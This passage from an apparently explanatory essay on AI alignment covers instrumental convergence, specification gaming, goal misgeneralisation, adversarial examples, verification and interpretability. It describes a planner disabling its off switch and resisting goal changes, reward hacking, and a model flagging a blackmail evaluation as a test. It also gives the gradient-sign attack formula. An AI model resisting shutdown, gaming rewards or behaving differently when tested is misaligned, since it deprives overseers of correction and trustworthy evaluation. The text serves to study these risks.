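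A planner without any instinct for survival could still decide to disable its off switch, just by comparing plans. Suppose a robot scores 1 if the table is clear by evening and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.90. If it disables the switch first, at a 2 per cent risk of breaking something it needs, its expected score is 0.98. A planner that picks the highest expected score therefore disables the switch. Nothing in this calculation is specific to tables, so a robot that sorts letters or searches for prime numbers would face the same comparison.

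The same argument applies to changing the robot's goal. If the owner replaces "clear tables" with "water the plants", the robot will clear fewer tables. It compares plans by its current goal, so a plan that allows the change scores badly. Omohundro expected almost all such systems to protect their utility functions, the formulas they use to score outcomes, though he discussed exceptions. Money, energy and computing power help with nearly any goal, so plans that gather them tend to score well.

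The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea famous in *Superintelligence* (2014). Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who doubts his conclusion, summarized his two theses in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that an intelligent agent will pursue survival, self-improvement and resources whenever these would help it achieve its final goal. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligent system with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible takes over all the world's resources to make them, and humanity dies out.

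These arguments concern idealised agents and hold only under certain conditions. Disabling the switch has to be worth the trouble, which it may not be if the task takes two minutes. The goal must also give no weight to the owner's wish to stop the robot, and Omohundro's "unless" allows for designers who add that weight. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* makes the stronger claim that all advanced AIs will pursue these goals, which the arithmetic does not support.

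To disable its off switch, the planner also needs to know that it has one. A planner like STRIPS, working from a list of facts about a table, a book and a newspaper, would never disable its switch, because no fact on the list connects the switch with the goal. A system with common sense would know that people turn machines off and that a machine that is off cannot clear a table. This matters for Case's first claim, because more knowledge would help the planner predict the broken vase but would also let it plan to disable the switch.

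### Early cases of specification gaming

Researchers meanwhile met small versions of Wiener's problem in the laboratory. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, at the University of Sussex, described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal. A computer set switches on a real circuit board to connect its transistors in different ways, measured the output of each arrangement, and kept and varied the ones that scored best. Some of the best-scoring circuits used the tracks on the board as an aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer instead of generating one. The score depended only on the output signal, so a received signal counted as much as a generated one.

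Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began a public list of such cases in 2018. In one of the best known, reported by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI in 2016, a program learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They wanted it to win races, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them repeatedly. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average about 20 per cent higher than human players.

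In another case on the list, a DeepMind team was training a simulated robot arm in 2017 to stack a red block on a blue one. Part of the reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, which is high when the block sits on top of another. The arm learned to turn the red block upside down where it lay. Quanta Magazine describes a programmer who connected a Roomba vacuum cleaner to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised bumps on the front bumper. The programmer hoped the Roomba would stop hitting the furniture, but it learned to drive backwards.

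Such a list doesn't show how often specification gaming happens, since nobody collects the runs in which the reward worked. The researchers also noticed each problem and could change the reward, so Wiener's condition about speed did not hold. The cases do show that gaming requires very little intelligence. Evolution on a circuit board, with no understanding of oscillators or radios, found a solution its designers had not thought of by trying variations and keeping those that scored well.

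None of these programs had any representation of what its designers wanted, so the cases also can't show whether a program with that kind of common sense would behave better.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used a thought experiment to argue against relying on patches to a flawed reward, a designer's natural response. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an "Outcome Pump", a time machine that keeps resetting time until the future fits its user's description. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he asks for her to be far away from it. The building explodes and throws her body clear. Yudkowsky then adds a regret button and makes the machine avoid almost every future in which the user presses it. A flaming beam kills the user as he reaches for the button. The Outcome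 Pump has no mind, so it can't have misunderstood him. It selects futures that fit a description, and correcting one omission in that description leaves the others in place.

### A theorem about incomplete goals

Whether the remaining omissions matter is partly a mathematical question. Suppose a delivery robot has ten units of effort to divide between speed, *s*, and care, *c*, and its owner values the result at ln *s* + ln *c*. Because of the logarithms, each further unit of either adds less than the one before, and having almost none of either is ruinous. But the owner forgets about care and gives the robot the goal of maximizing ln *s*.

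| Speed *s* | Care *c* | Stated goal, ln *s* | True value, ln *s* + ln *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |
| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | 2.30 | −6.91 |

If the robot starts at the top of the table, its owner will be pleased at first, because the true value rises until the effort is evenly split. The true value then falls, returning to its starting level when *s* reaches 8, and any further increase in the stated goal leaves the owner worse off than at the start. Between the last two rows, the stated goal rises by only about 0.001 while the true value drops by 4.6, and the true value keeps falling without limit as *c* approaches zero. A weak optimiser that got stuck at *s* = 5 would have served the owner better than a strong one.

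In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that this happens under fairly general conditions. In their model, the world has *L* attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility rises continuously with every attribute, but limited resources prevent them all from rising together. The robot's goal covers only some of the attributes, and its score rises with each of those. The robot changes the world gradually, and given enough time it gets as close as it can to the highest score available.

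If the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the goal ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could score higher by reducing an omitted attribute a little further and using the freed resources to increase one the goal includes.

The main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete goal eventually brings the person's utility down to *u* or below, however low *u* is. The first is that at least one attribute missing from the goal can fall far enough. The second is that, for every *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* to the person is compact, which here means that it includes its edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

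The proof starts from the acceptable state that scores highest on the robot's goal, which exists because the set is compact. From there, the robot can raise its score by giving up some of an attribute missing from its goal to get more of one the goal includes. The new state scores higher than every acceptable state, so it can't be acceptable. A robot heading for the highest possible score therefore has to leave the acceptable states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse, that if the sets are not all compact, there is some incomplete goal that a robot can pursue to the limit while the person's utility keeps returning to a fixed level. The delivery robot fits the theorem if speed and care are measured by their logarithms, since the logarithm of *c* has no lower limit.

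The paper's result depends heavily on the proviso about how far a missing attribute can fall. In one of its examples, a system recommends content online, and its designers equally value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. When the system's goal includes only revenue and engagement, total utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls.

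But if none of the four can drop below zero, the outcome is much milder. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. A system that puts everything equally into revenue and engagement ends with about 7.07 of each, for a total of 14.1, which is a real loss but hardly a catastrophe. The theorem predicts catastrophe only when something the goal leaves out can become catastrophically bad, and only for a system that never stops at "good enough".

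Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined two remedies, both of which work in the model. The first is to make the robot leave unchanged every attribute missing from its goal. Suppose the delivery robot starts with *s* = 2, *c* = 4 and four unused units of effort. It can put those units into speed but cannot change care, so it ends at *s* = 6 and *c* = 4, and the true value rises from 2.08 to 3.18. This is safe and close to the best possible value of 3.22. However, the robot has to know which attributes to leave alone, and its owner gave it an incomplete goal because nobody could list them all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this will be hard to do reliably.

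The other remedy is to let the person change the goal at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because a robot might sacrifice a great deal of care for a tiny gain in speed before the first interval ends. Against such a robot, the safest policy is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which sacrifices a missing attribute only as far as its goal requires. The person then sets the goal to include the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. For the delivery robot, this value is 1/*s* for speed and 1/*c* for care. At *s* = 2 and *c* = 8, the values are 0.5 and 0.125, so the owner asks for speed. At an even split, which is the best one, both are 0.2 and the owner stops the robot.

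With more attributes, neither remedy alone is guaranteed to reach the best outcome, but combining them does. At each interval, the goal includes only the attributes that currently add the most and the least value per unit, and the robot holds all the others fixed.

Changing the goal works only if the robot acts slowly compared with its supervisor and does not interfere with the change. Wiener had doubted that machines would be slow enough, and Omohundro gave a reason to expect them to interfere. The theorem makes the need for correction precise, but it can't show that correction will be possible.

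The model does not depend on what the robot understands. Even if the robot knew everything about care, including that its owner misses it, the result would be the same as long as it kept maximising a goal that leaves care out. Critics of the whole argument deny that an intelligent system would keep maximising such a goal.

### Whether understanding removes the danger

In an early exchange, Yudkowsky criticised a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard by imagining a superintelligent system whose goal depends on a neural network trained to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. Once the system could build things molecule by molecule, it might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces, because the network would classify them as smiles. Hibbard objected that such a machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a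 human face.

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore developed Hibbard's answer into a general attack in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. His main target was the story of a machine that is told to make people happy and so puts everybody on a dopamine drip. He thought such stories assume a particular design, in which a logical planner maximises a single explicit formula. Such a machine knows that its reasoning can go wrong, and everyone's protests against the drip are strong evidence that it has, yet the machine carries on as if its conclusions could not be false. Loosemore called this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argued that a machine with such a contradiction at its core would have made absurd decisions throughout its development and would never have become intelligent enough to threaten anyone.

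He preferred a design closer to a neural network, in which very many weak constraints together determine what the system believes and does. Any single constraint can be violated, but a plan that violates a great many at once, as the drip does, would be rejected. He noted that nobody had built a generally intelligent machine of the logical kind, whereas the roughly seven billion people then alive were intelligences of the other kind.

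*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply posted under the essay, argues that Loosemore mistook a point about goals for one about beliefs. On this account, the machine correctly concludes from the protests that its programmers regard the drip as a mistake. This changes its beliefs about them, but it was not built to pursue their approval. The smiley case works the same way. The system's general knowledge is enough to tell a smiley from a person, but the system uses that knowledge to predict the results of its actions, and the face-recognising network then scores the prediction. The fault is in this scoring rather than in the knowledge that Hibbard's objection addresses.

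In the discussion, Loosemore agreed that certain planning mechanisms "absolutely would" produce the crazy behaviour, but claimed that they would never become dangerous. He gave the example of a gardening machine that is told to pick strawberries and chooses a flamethrower, although it predicts that only charcoal will reach the kitchen. This machine fails at its own goal of delivering strawberries, and a planner that regularly made such mistakes would indeed be incompetent. The machine that supplies the drip, however, succeeds completely by the formula it was given. It could learn physics, medicine and persuasion as well as any other machine, because all of them help it to supply the drip.

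Loosemore's argument is stronger when he asks why anyone would build the machine this way. Its programmers could add code that makes it check each plan with them before acting. Yudkowsky called this an extremely good idea, but worried that the machine might satisfy the check by rewiring the programmers' brains so that they approve. Loosemore asked why the machine would not first have to check whether they wanted to be rewired.

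Who is right depends on how the designers write the check. Rewiring may well be the best way to get approval if approval is one more quantity to maximise, but it fails the check if every action must be approved in advance, though the designers still have to define what counts as approval. Loosemore's weak constraints also fall outside Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because such a system need not push any score to its limit. The theorem therefore doesn't refute him, but it also gives no reason to think the constraints would together match what people want.

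In 2013, the LessWrong writer Rob Bensinger answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument, summing up the opposing view as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He granted that a superintelligence would understand what people mean by a wish, but asked how programmers could make it act on that understanding. They have to write the goal at the start, while the program is still too weak to grasp an instruction such as "do what I mean", so they must define that instruction in code themselves. If they define it badly, the program may later work out what they meant, but it has no reason to adopt that meaning as its goal.

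This part of the argument assumes that developers give a system its goals before it understands what words mean. Language models reverse that order, learning what words mean from an enormous amount of text before developers train them to follow instructions. A developer can therefore refer to "what the user means" without defining it in code. Bensinger's more general point still holds, because training has to make the model act on the meaning it has learned, and a reward that people can measure may again leave something out.

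Mitchell's doubt is more fundamental than Loosemore's, because she questions whether anyone can insert goals into a machine at all. In Quanta Magazine, she objects that most discussions imagine a machine that surpasses people at every cognitive task yet lacks humanlike common sense and has no goals until somebody supplies them. She writes that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports this possibility. Human intelligence is closely connected to people's values, sense of self and social surroundings, and she thinks a generally intelligent machine's goals would have to develop out of its own upbringing in a similar way.

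This is a good reason to distrust the picture of a mind waiting for instructions, but a weaker reason to feel safe. Understanding what people want is different from serving them. A fraudster understands what his victims want, often better than they do, and uses that knowledge against them. If a machine's goals grow out of its upbringing, they may also turn out badly, and nobody will have a written goal to inspect.

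Loosemore would expect a system with common sense to notice when a plan conflicts with what its designers evidently intended, and to stop or ask. On this view, unwanted solutions should become rarer as the system's understanding improves, and most of the remaining ones should come from real misunderstandings. Mitchell would expect few literal-minded disasters from a machine of humanlike intelligence, because its goals and its common sense would have developed together.

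Yudkowsky and Bensinger would expect the system to describe correctly what its designers wanted, but to do something else wherever its training had rewarded that instead. Better understanding might even help it find more unwanted solutions. One could test the two accounts by asking a system whether the person who set a task would approve of a certain shortcut, then watching whether the system takes it. Loosemore's account fits if the system takes only the shortcuts that it wrongly believes the person would accept. Yudkowsky's fits if the system says that the person would object and takes the shortcut anyway.

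The test slightly favours Yudkowsky, because he also expected that a system might work well throughout its development and produce catastrophic results only once it was more intelligent than its programmers. Good behaviour from a system less intelligent than its programmers would therefore count only a little against him, while a system that knowingly misbehaved would count against Loosemore straight away.

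## Neural networks that recognise but cannot be checked (2012 to 2026)

Decades of writing down common sense never produced a program that could recognise a vase on a table. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, showed how well a neural network could recognise objects by learning from examples. Their network, AlexNet, had 60 million weights. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into a thousand categories, and entered it in the ImageNet contest. The right category was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

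A checker can go through a STRIPS plan action by action and compare the final list of facts with the goal. Someone could also go through AlexNet's calculation step by step, multiplying numbers, adding them up, replacing negative totals with zero and passing the results on. The arithmetic would almost certainly be correct, but checking it would not show whether the picture contains a cat. The weights contain no written rule for "cat", and a checker can compare the final score only with a person's opinion of the picture.

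Developers therefore test the network on labelled pictures held back from training and count its mistakes. The count gives a fair estimate of how often the network will be wrong on similar pictures, but developers cannot tell from it which of those pictures the network will get wrong, or how it will perform on pictures of another kind.

### Pictures altered to cause a mistake

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make image classifiers fail by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The best-known of these "adversarial examples" appeared a year later in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy. A network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. After the researchers changed every pixel by a tiny amount, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

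Their method turns training around. Training works out how to change each weight so that the error *L* shrinks. The attack leaves the weights alone and works out, for each number in the picture *x*, whether raising or lowering it makes the error grow. It then moves every number by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*).

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A unit might add up *n* inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size *m*. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε*mn*. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels supplies 150,528 inputs. With ε = 0.007 and *m* = 0.01, the total rises by about 10.5, although each input has moved by less than 1 per cent of its range.

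The trick also works on physical objects. Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a specially designed surface pattern and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the pictures and a turtle in two.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, gave a reason to think that these failures reflect how networks normally recognise pictures, which differs from how people do. Ilyas and colleagues altered ordinary pictures until a network assigned each one to a different, randomly chosen category, and then relabelled the pictures to match. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs. A new network trained only on these pictures got 63 per cent right when tested on ordinary pictures with correct labels, where guessing among the ten categories would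 have got 10 per cent.

The invisible patterns must therefore carry real information about what a picture shows. A network that relies on them does recognise cats, but partly from evidence that people can't see. The word "intuition" fits awkwardly here, because people's own intuition is then a poor guide to which pictures will fool the network.

### A goal that nobody chose

The second kind of failure occurs in networks that act. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the character still cleared the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

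Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the skills carry over to the new setting but the intended goal does not. The boat circled in a lagoon because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. In this case the designers rewarded getting the coin, as they intended, but going to the right-hand end earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in the training favoured one goal over the other.

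The team found the same pattern in a maze game that rewarded opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key made sense. When the team made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the network kept collecting keys it did not need.

A standard test would have missed both failures. In CoinRun, for example, new levels from the same generator would also have had the coin on the right, and the network would have passed. Moving the coin in just a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much rarer, but a designer has to know which coincidence to break. The results show that a correct reward is not enough to ensure that a network learns the intended goal, but they don't show how common the problem is elsewhere, because the researchers chose simple games that would bring it out.

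### Mistakes that fall on some people

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that guess from a photograph whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's program was wrong on 12.1 per cent of all the faces, but its error rate was 0.3 per cent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women.

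Buolamwini and Gebru could not see what data the companies had used, but they found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80 per cent of one public collection of faces that researchers used for testing and about 86 per cent of another. A shortage of darker faces in the companies' data is therefore the most likely cause. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested newer versions in 2019, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent and IBM's from 34.7 to 17.0 per cent.

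So a company can greatly reduce this kind of bias once it knows about it. But two researchers found it by counting the mistakes separately for each group, not by looking at the weights, so a bias against a group that nobody thinks to count would stay hidden.

### Proving a property for every nearby picture

Verification can avoid the missing definition of "cat" by asking for something more modest. Take one picture, *x*₀, that a person has labelled *c*, and write *f*ₖ(*x*) for the network's score for category *k*. The network is locally robust at *x*₀ with radius ε if

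*f*_c(*x*) > *f*ₖ(*x*) for every other category *k*,

for every picture *x* whose numbers all lie within ε of those in *x*₀. In words, no small change to this picture alters the answer.

Testing can't establish even this. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, stores each picture as 3,072 brightness values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures to test, a number with 1,466 digits, so a verifier has to reason about all of them together.

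Most of the networks in question are built from units that output max(0, *z*), which means their total *z* if it is positive and zero otherwise. Here is a network with two of them:

*y* = max(0, *x* − 1) + max(0, 1 − *x*), with *x* between 0.9 and 1.1.

The simplest method bounds each unit separately. Both *x* − 1 and 1 − *x* lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so each unit outputs at most 0.1, which gives an upper bound of 0.2 on *y*. But the two units never reach 0.1 together, because the first does so only when *x* is 1.1 and the second only when *x* is 0.9. The true maximum of *y* is 0.1. A verifier that works with separate bounds can't prove that *y* is at most 0.15 unless it splits the problem into cases. If *x* is at least 1, the second unit outputs 0 and *y* = *x* − 1. If *x* is below 1, the first unit outputs 0 and *y* = 1 − *x*. In both cases *y* is at most 0.1.

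Each additional unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits.

Better tools delay splitting by tracking how each unit depends on the input. While *z* stays between −0.1 and 0.1, max(0, *z*) never rises above the straight line (*z* + 0.1)/2. Adding the lines for the two units gives (*x* − 0.9)/2 + (1.1 − *x*)/2. The *x* cancels, leaving a bound of exactly 0.1 without splitting. Other networks still need splitting for a tighter bound. For *x* between 0.9 and 1.1, max(0, *x* − 1) − max(0, *x* − 0.95) never exceeds 0, but the best straight lines prove only that it is at most 0.025. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the strongest tools combine straight-line bounds with splitting and do both on graphics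 chips.

No known method avoids the doubling in every case. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether any allowed input makes such a network violate a given property is NP-complete. Nobody has a fast general method for any of the many NP-complete problems, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

Anyone who could always verify networks quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly, because a network can encode it. 3-SAT is the logic problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". In the network, the inputs *a*, *b* and *c* are 1 for true and 0 for false. A unit that computes max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*)) then outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The network subtracts all the clause units from 1, so the result reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Two more units per variable can rule out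 in-between values by computing |2*a* − 1|, which equals 1 only when *a* is 0 or 1.

The theorem is about the worst case. The competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

### What the tools can handle in 2026

α,β-CROWN, from a team at the University of Illinois, won in 2026. For each task, a tool tries within a time limit to prove the property or find an input that violates it. The table gives the winner's results on six sets of tasks.

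| Networks | Weights | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Object recognition, 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

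The collision networks have 300 units each. When researchers first verified them, some properties took days and some runs never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 tasks with a limit of about two minutes per task. VGGNet16 is ten thousand times larger, but its tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them, and verifying a change that leaves most units firmly on or off requires little splitting into cases. The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, of George Mason University, made the same point with a program that makes a network harder to verify without changing what it computes.

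These success rates are not typical, because the contestants voted on which tasks to count and the people who proposed some of the picture sets had removed the easy cases. Even so, the traffic sign result is poor, since no tool proved any of the 45 properties.

A developer can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ordinary networks classify well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Ladner and colleagues report that one network trained for verification with a radius of two brightness steps classified 83.5 per cent correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove it robust on 66.0 per cent. With a radius of eight steps out of 255, which is still a barely visible change, a network of the same design classified 57.2 per cent correctly and could be proved robust on 35.5 per cent.

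The verifiers themselves make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a violation they reported. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. ACT may be right, though it gave ten wrong answers on other tasks. A false proof would probably go unnoticed, because nobody knows the true answers and the proposers had already removed pictures on which an attack succeeded.

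Anyone can check a reported violation by running the supplied input through the network, but a claim that a property holds usually comes with no comparable evidence. The organisers eventually want to require a proof for such claims. This seems more urgent because a team at Stony Brook University had an AI agent write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

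Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, write that guarantees for neural networks often rest on simplified assumptions or heavy computation. The competition supports both complaints, and the first seems more serious to me because faster computers won't remove it. Local robustness addresses the altered panda, but not a program that is reliably wrong about darker-skinned women, since its answer may be stable under small changes. Nor would it catch the CoinRun network, which could still run past the coin if every pixel changed slightly.

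Engineers can require more of a network when its inputs have a clear meaning. The collision networks take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and the properties are rules about what advice to give in which situation. The numbers that represent a sentence have no such clear meaning. The sentence filters are meant to recognise, for instance, when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. To cover the different ways a user might ask, researchers generated rephrasings of a sentence, used another network to turn each into a list of numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The filter must give the same answer everywhere in the box. But the box can contain points that match no sentence, and it can leave out a rephrasing that nobody generated, so a proof about the box does not guarantee the right answer for every phrasing.

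### Reading a language model's unspoken words

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network stand for. If they could do this completely, they might spot a wrong goal or a bias without having to guess which test would reveal it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) is an ambitious recent attempt from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

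A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a long list of numbers through its layers. Each layer takes in the list and adds to its numbers, and a final step turns the list into a score for every token that might come next. To interpret the list partway through, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to each number at a middle layer alters the final list, at that token and at later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. If raising a number by 0.01 raises some final number by 0.03 in one text and by 0.01 in another, the average effect is 2 per unit. These averages form a matrix *J*. For a list *h* from the middle layer, the method computes *W* · *J* · *h*, with some rescaling, where *W* is the model's own final step. This ranks tokens by how strongly *h* tends to make the model output them, immediately or later.

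They call this the Jacobian lens. In one trial, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in the intermediate layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the model's text. In another, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, and the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the part of the inner list that stood for soccer with the part that stood for rugby, the model answered "rugby". This second result matters more, because replacing something that merely accompanied the answer would not have changed it.

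They also used the lens to look for hidden motives. In a well-known test, an AI assistant reads emails revealing that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 71 per cent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario" from the model's inner lists, it mentioned a test in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

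The first 180 runs alone would have been too reassuring. This is an advance on testing from outside. However, the evidence comes from six versions of one scenario, and removing parts of a network's state may disturb it in ways unrelated to spotting a test.

A clean reading from the lens would be much weaker evidence than an alarming one. The lens picks out a part of the inner lists that never accounts for more than 10 per cent of their variation, and the basic method finds only ideas that fit in a single token. In a further experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in the past tense and asked for the next word. The model respected the tense, so it must have been using that information somewhere, but "past" appeared in the lens only when they asked the model about the time of the events.

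The model can evidently act on something that the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues accept this, and say that a sufficiently practised kind of misbehaviour might also bypass the part they can read. In 2026, then, interpretability can establish that a particular idea is present and affects what a model does in the cases examined. It can't certify that a bad motive is absent, and it gives no guarantee for inputs that nobody has tried. (Whether the reasoning that a model writes out reports the real process is a separate question.)

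### Planning inside the network

The silent sum has two steps, and the second depends on the first, so by Case's definitions it is logic, even though it happens in a system that is supposed to have only intuition. Board games and puzzles provide clearer evidence, because researchers know what a plan would look like.

Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero. The program normally combines its network with a search through possible moves, but they switched the search off and had the network pick a move in a single pass. They chose puzzles with one clear best line of play and trained a probe, a simple formula that tries to read a particular fact from a network's inner numbers. The probe predicted the best move two turns ahead, after the opponent's reply, with 92 per cent accuracy.

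A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the network's internal numbers, one square of the board at a time. Changing the numbers for the square where the later move would land damaged the network's choice of its *first* move far more than changing those for most other squares, so the network was choosing the first move partly because of the later one.

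In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play it by reward alone, with no search routine. The network passes its inner numbers through the same layers several times before each move, and it solved more puzzles when given extra passes before the first move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues trained probes on a network of this design to predict from its inner numbers whether a box would later leave each square, and in which direction. The routes the probes recovered grew over successive passes, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and changed when a route turned out not to work. When the team wrote a different route into the inner numbers,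 the network usually followed it.

Neither study shows that networks plan in general. The chess positions were puzzles that reward looking ahead, and two turns is a short way to look. But both studies are strong evidence against treating logic and intuition as two kinds of machine. Nobody gave these networks a planning procedure, and they learned something that works like one because it earned reward. The chess network's steps are spread over its layers, so its move arrives in one pass and looks like pure intuition.

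This makes Case's second claim less accurate and more worrying. A learned system may well contain steps that a person would want to check, and its developers may not know it. Researchers could look for such steps in chess and Sokoban because they knew a plan would be about the squares of the board. They have no comparable guide to what a plan would be about when a language model is answering emails.

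## Search guided by a neural network (2016 to 2025)

Leela Chess Zero's design follows AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed from AlphaGo. AlphaGo united logic and intuition in 2016 by pairing a neural network with a search, although Case wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to unite them. AlphaGo united them only in a closed world, where a few exact rules determine what every move does and who has won.

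### How the network guides the search

Nobody found a scoring formula like Deep Blue's that worked well for Go, because the game is too subtle, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Go also allows about 250 moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, so a search that tries every move soon has too many positions to check.

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used two neural networks. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, and a value network estimates who will win from a given position. They first trained the policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it by having it play against itself. The value network learned to predict the winners of self-play games.

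The program builds a tree of possible continuations. On each visit, it follows moves from the current position down the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't examined before, which it adds to the tree. The value network scores that position, and the program uses the score to update the average for every move on the path. After using all its visits, the program normally plays the move it has tried most often.

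At each step down the tree, the program follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*).

*Q* is the average score the search has found after that move, where 1 is a certain win and 0 a certain loss. *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *n* is the number of times the search has tried the move, and *N* is the number of times it has visited the position. The constant *c* sets how much the program explores. Here are three moves with *c* = 1 and *N* = 100, so √*N* is 10.

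| Move | *Q* | *P* | *n* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.50 + 6/81 = 0.574 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.3 | 20 | 0.45 + 3/21 = 0.593 |
| C | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 + 0.01/1 = 0.010 |

The program tries B next. A has done better so far, but the search has already tried it 80 times.

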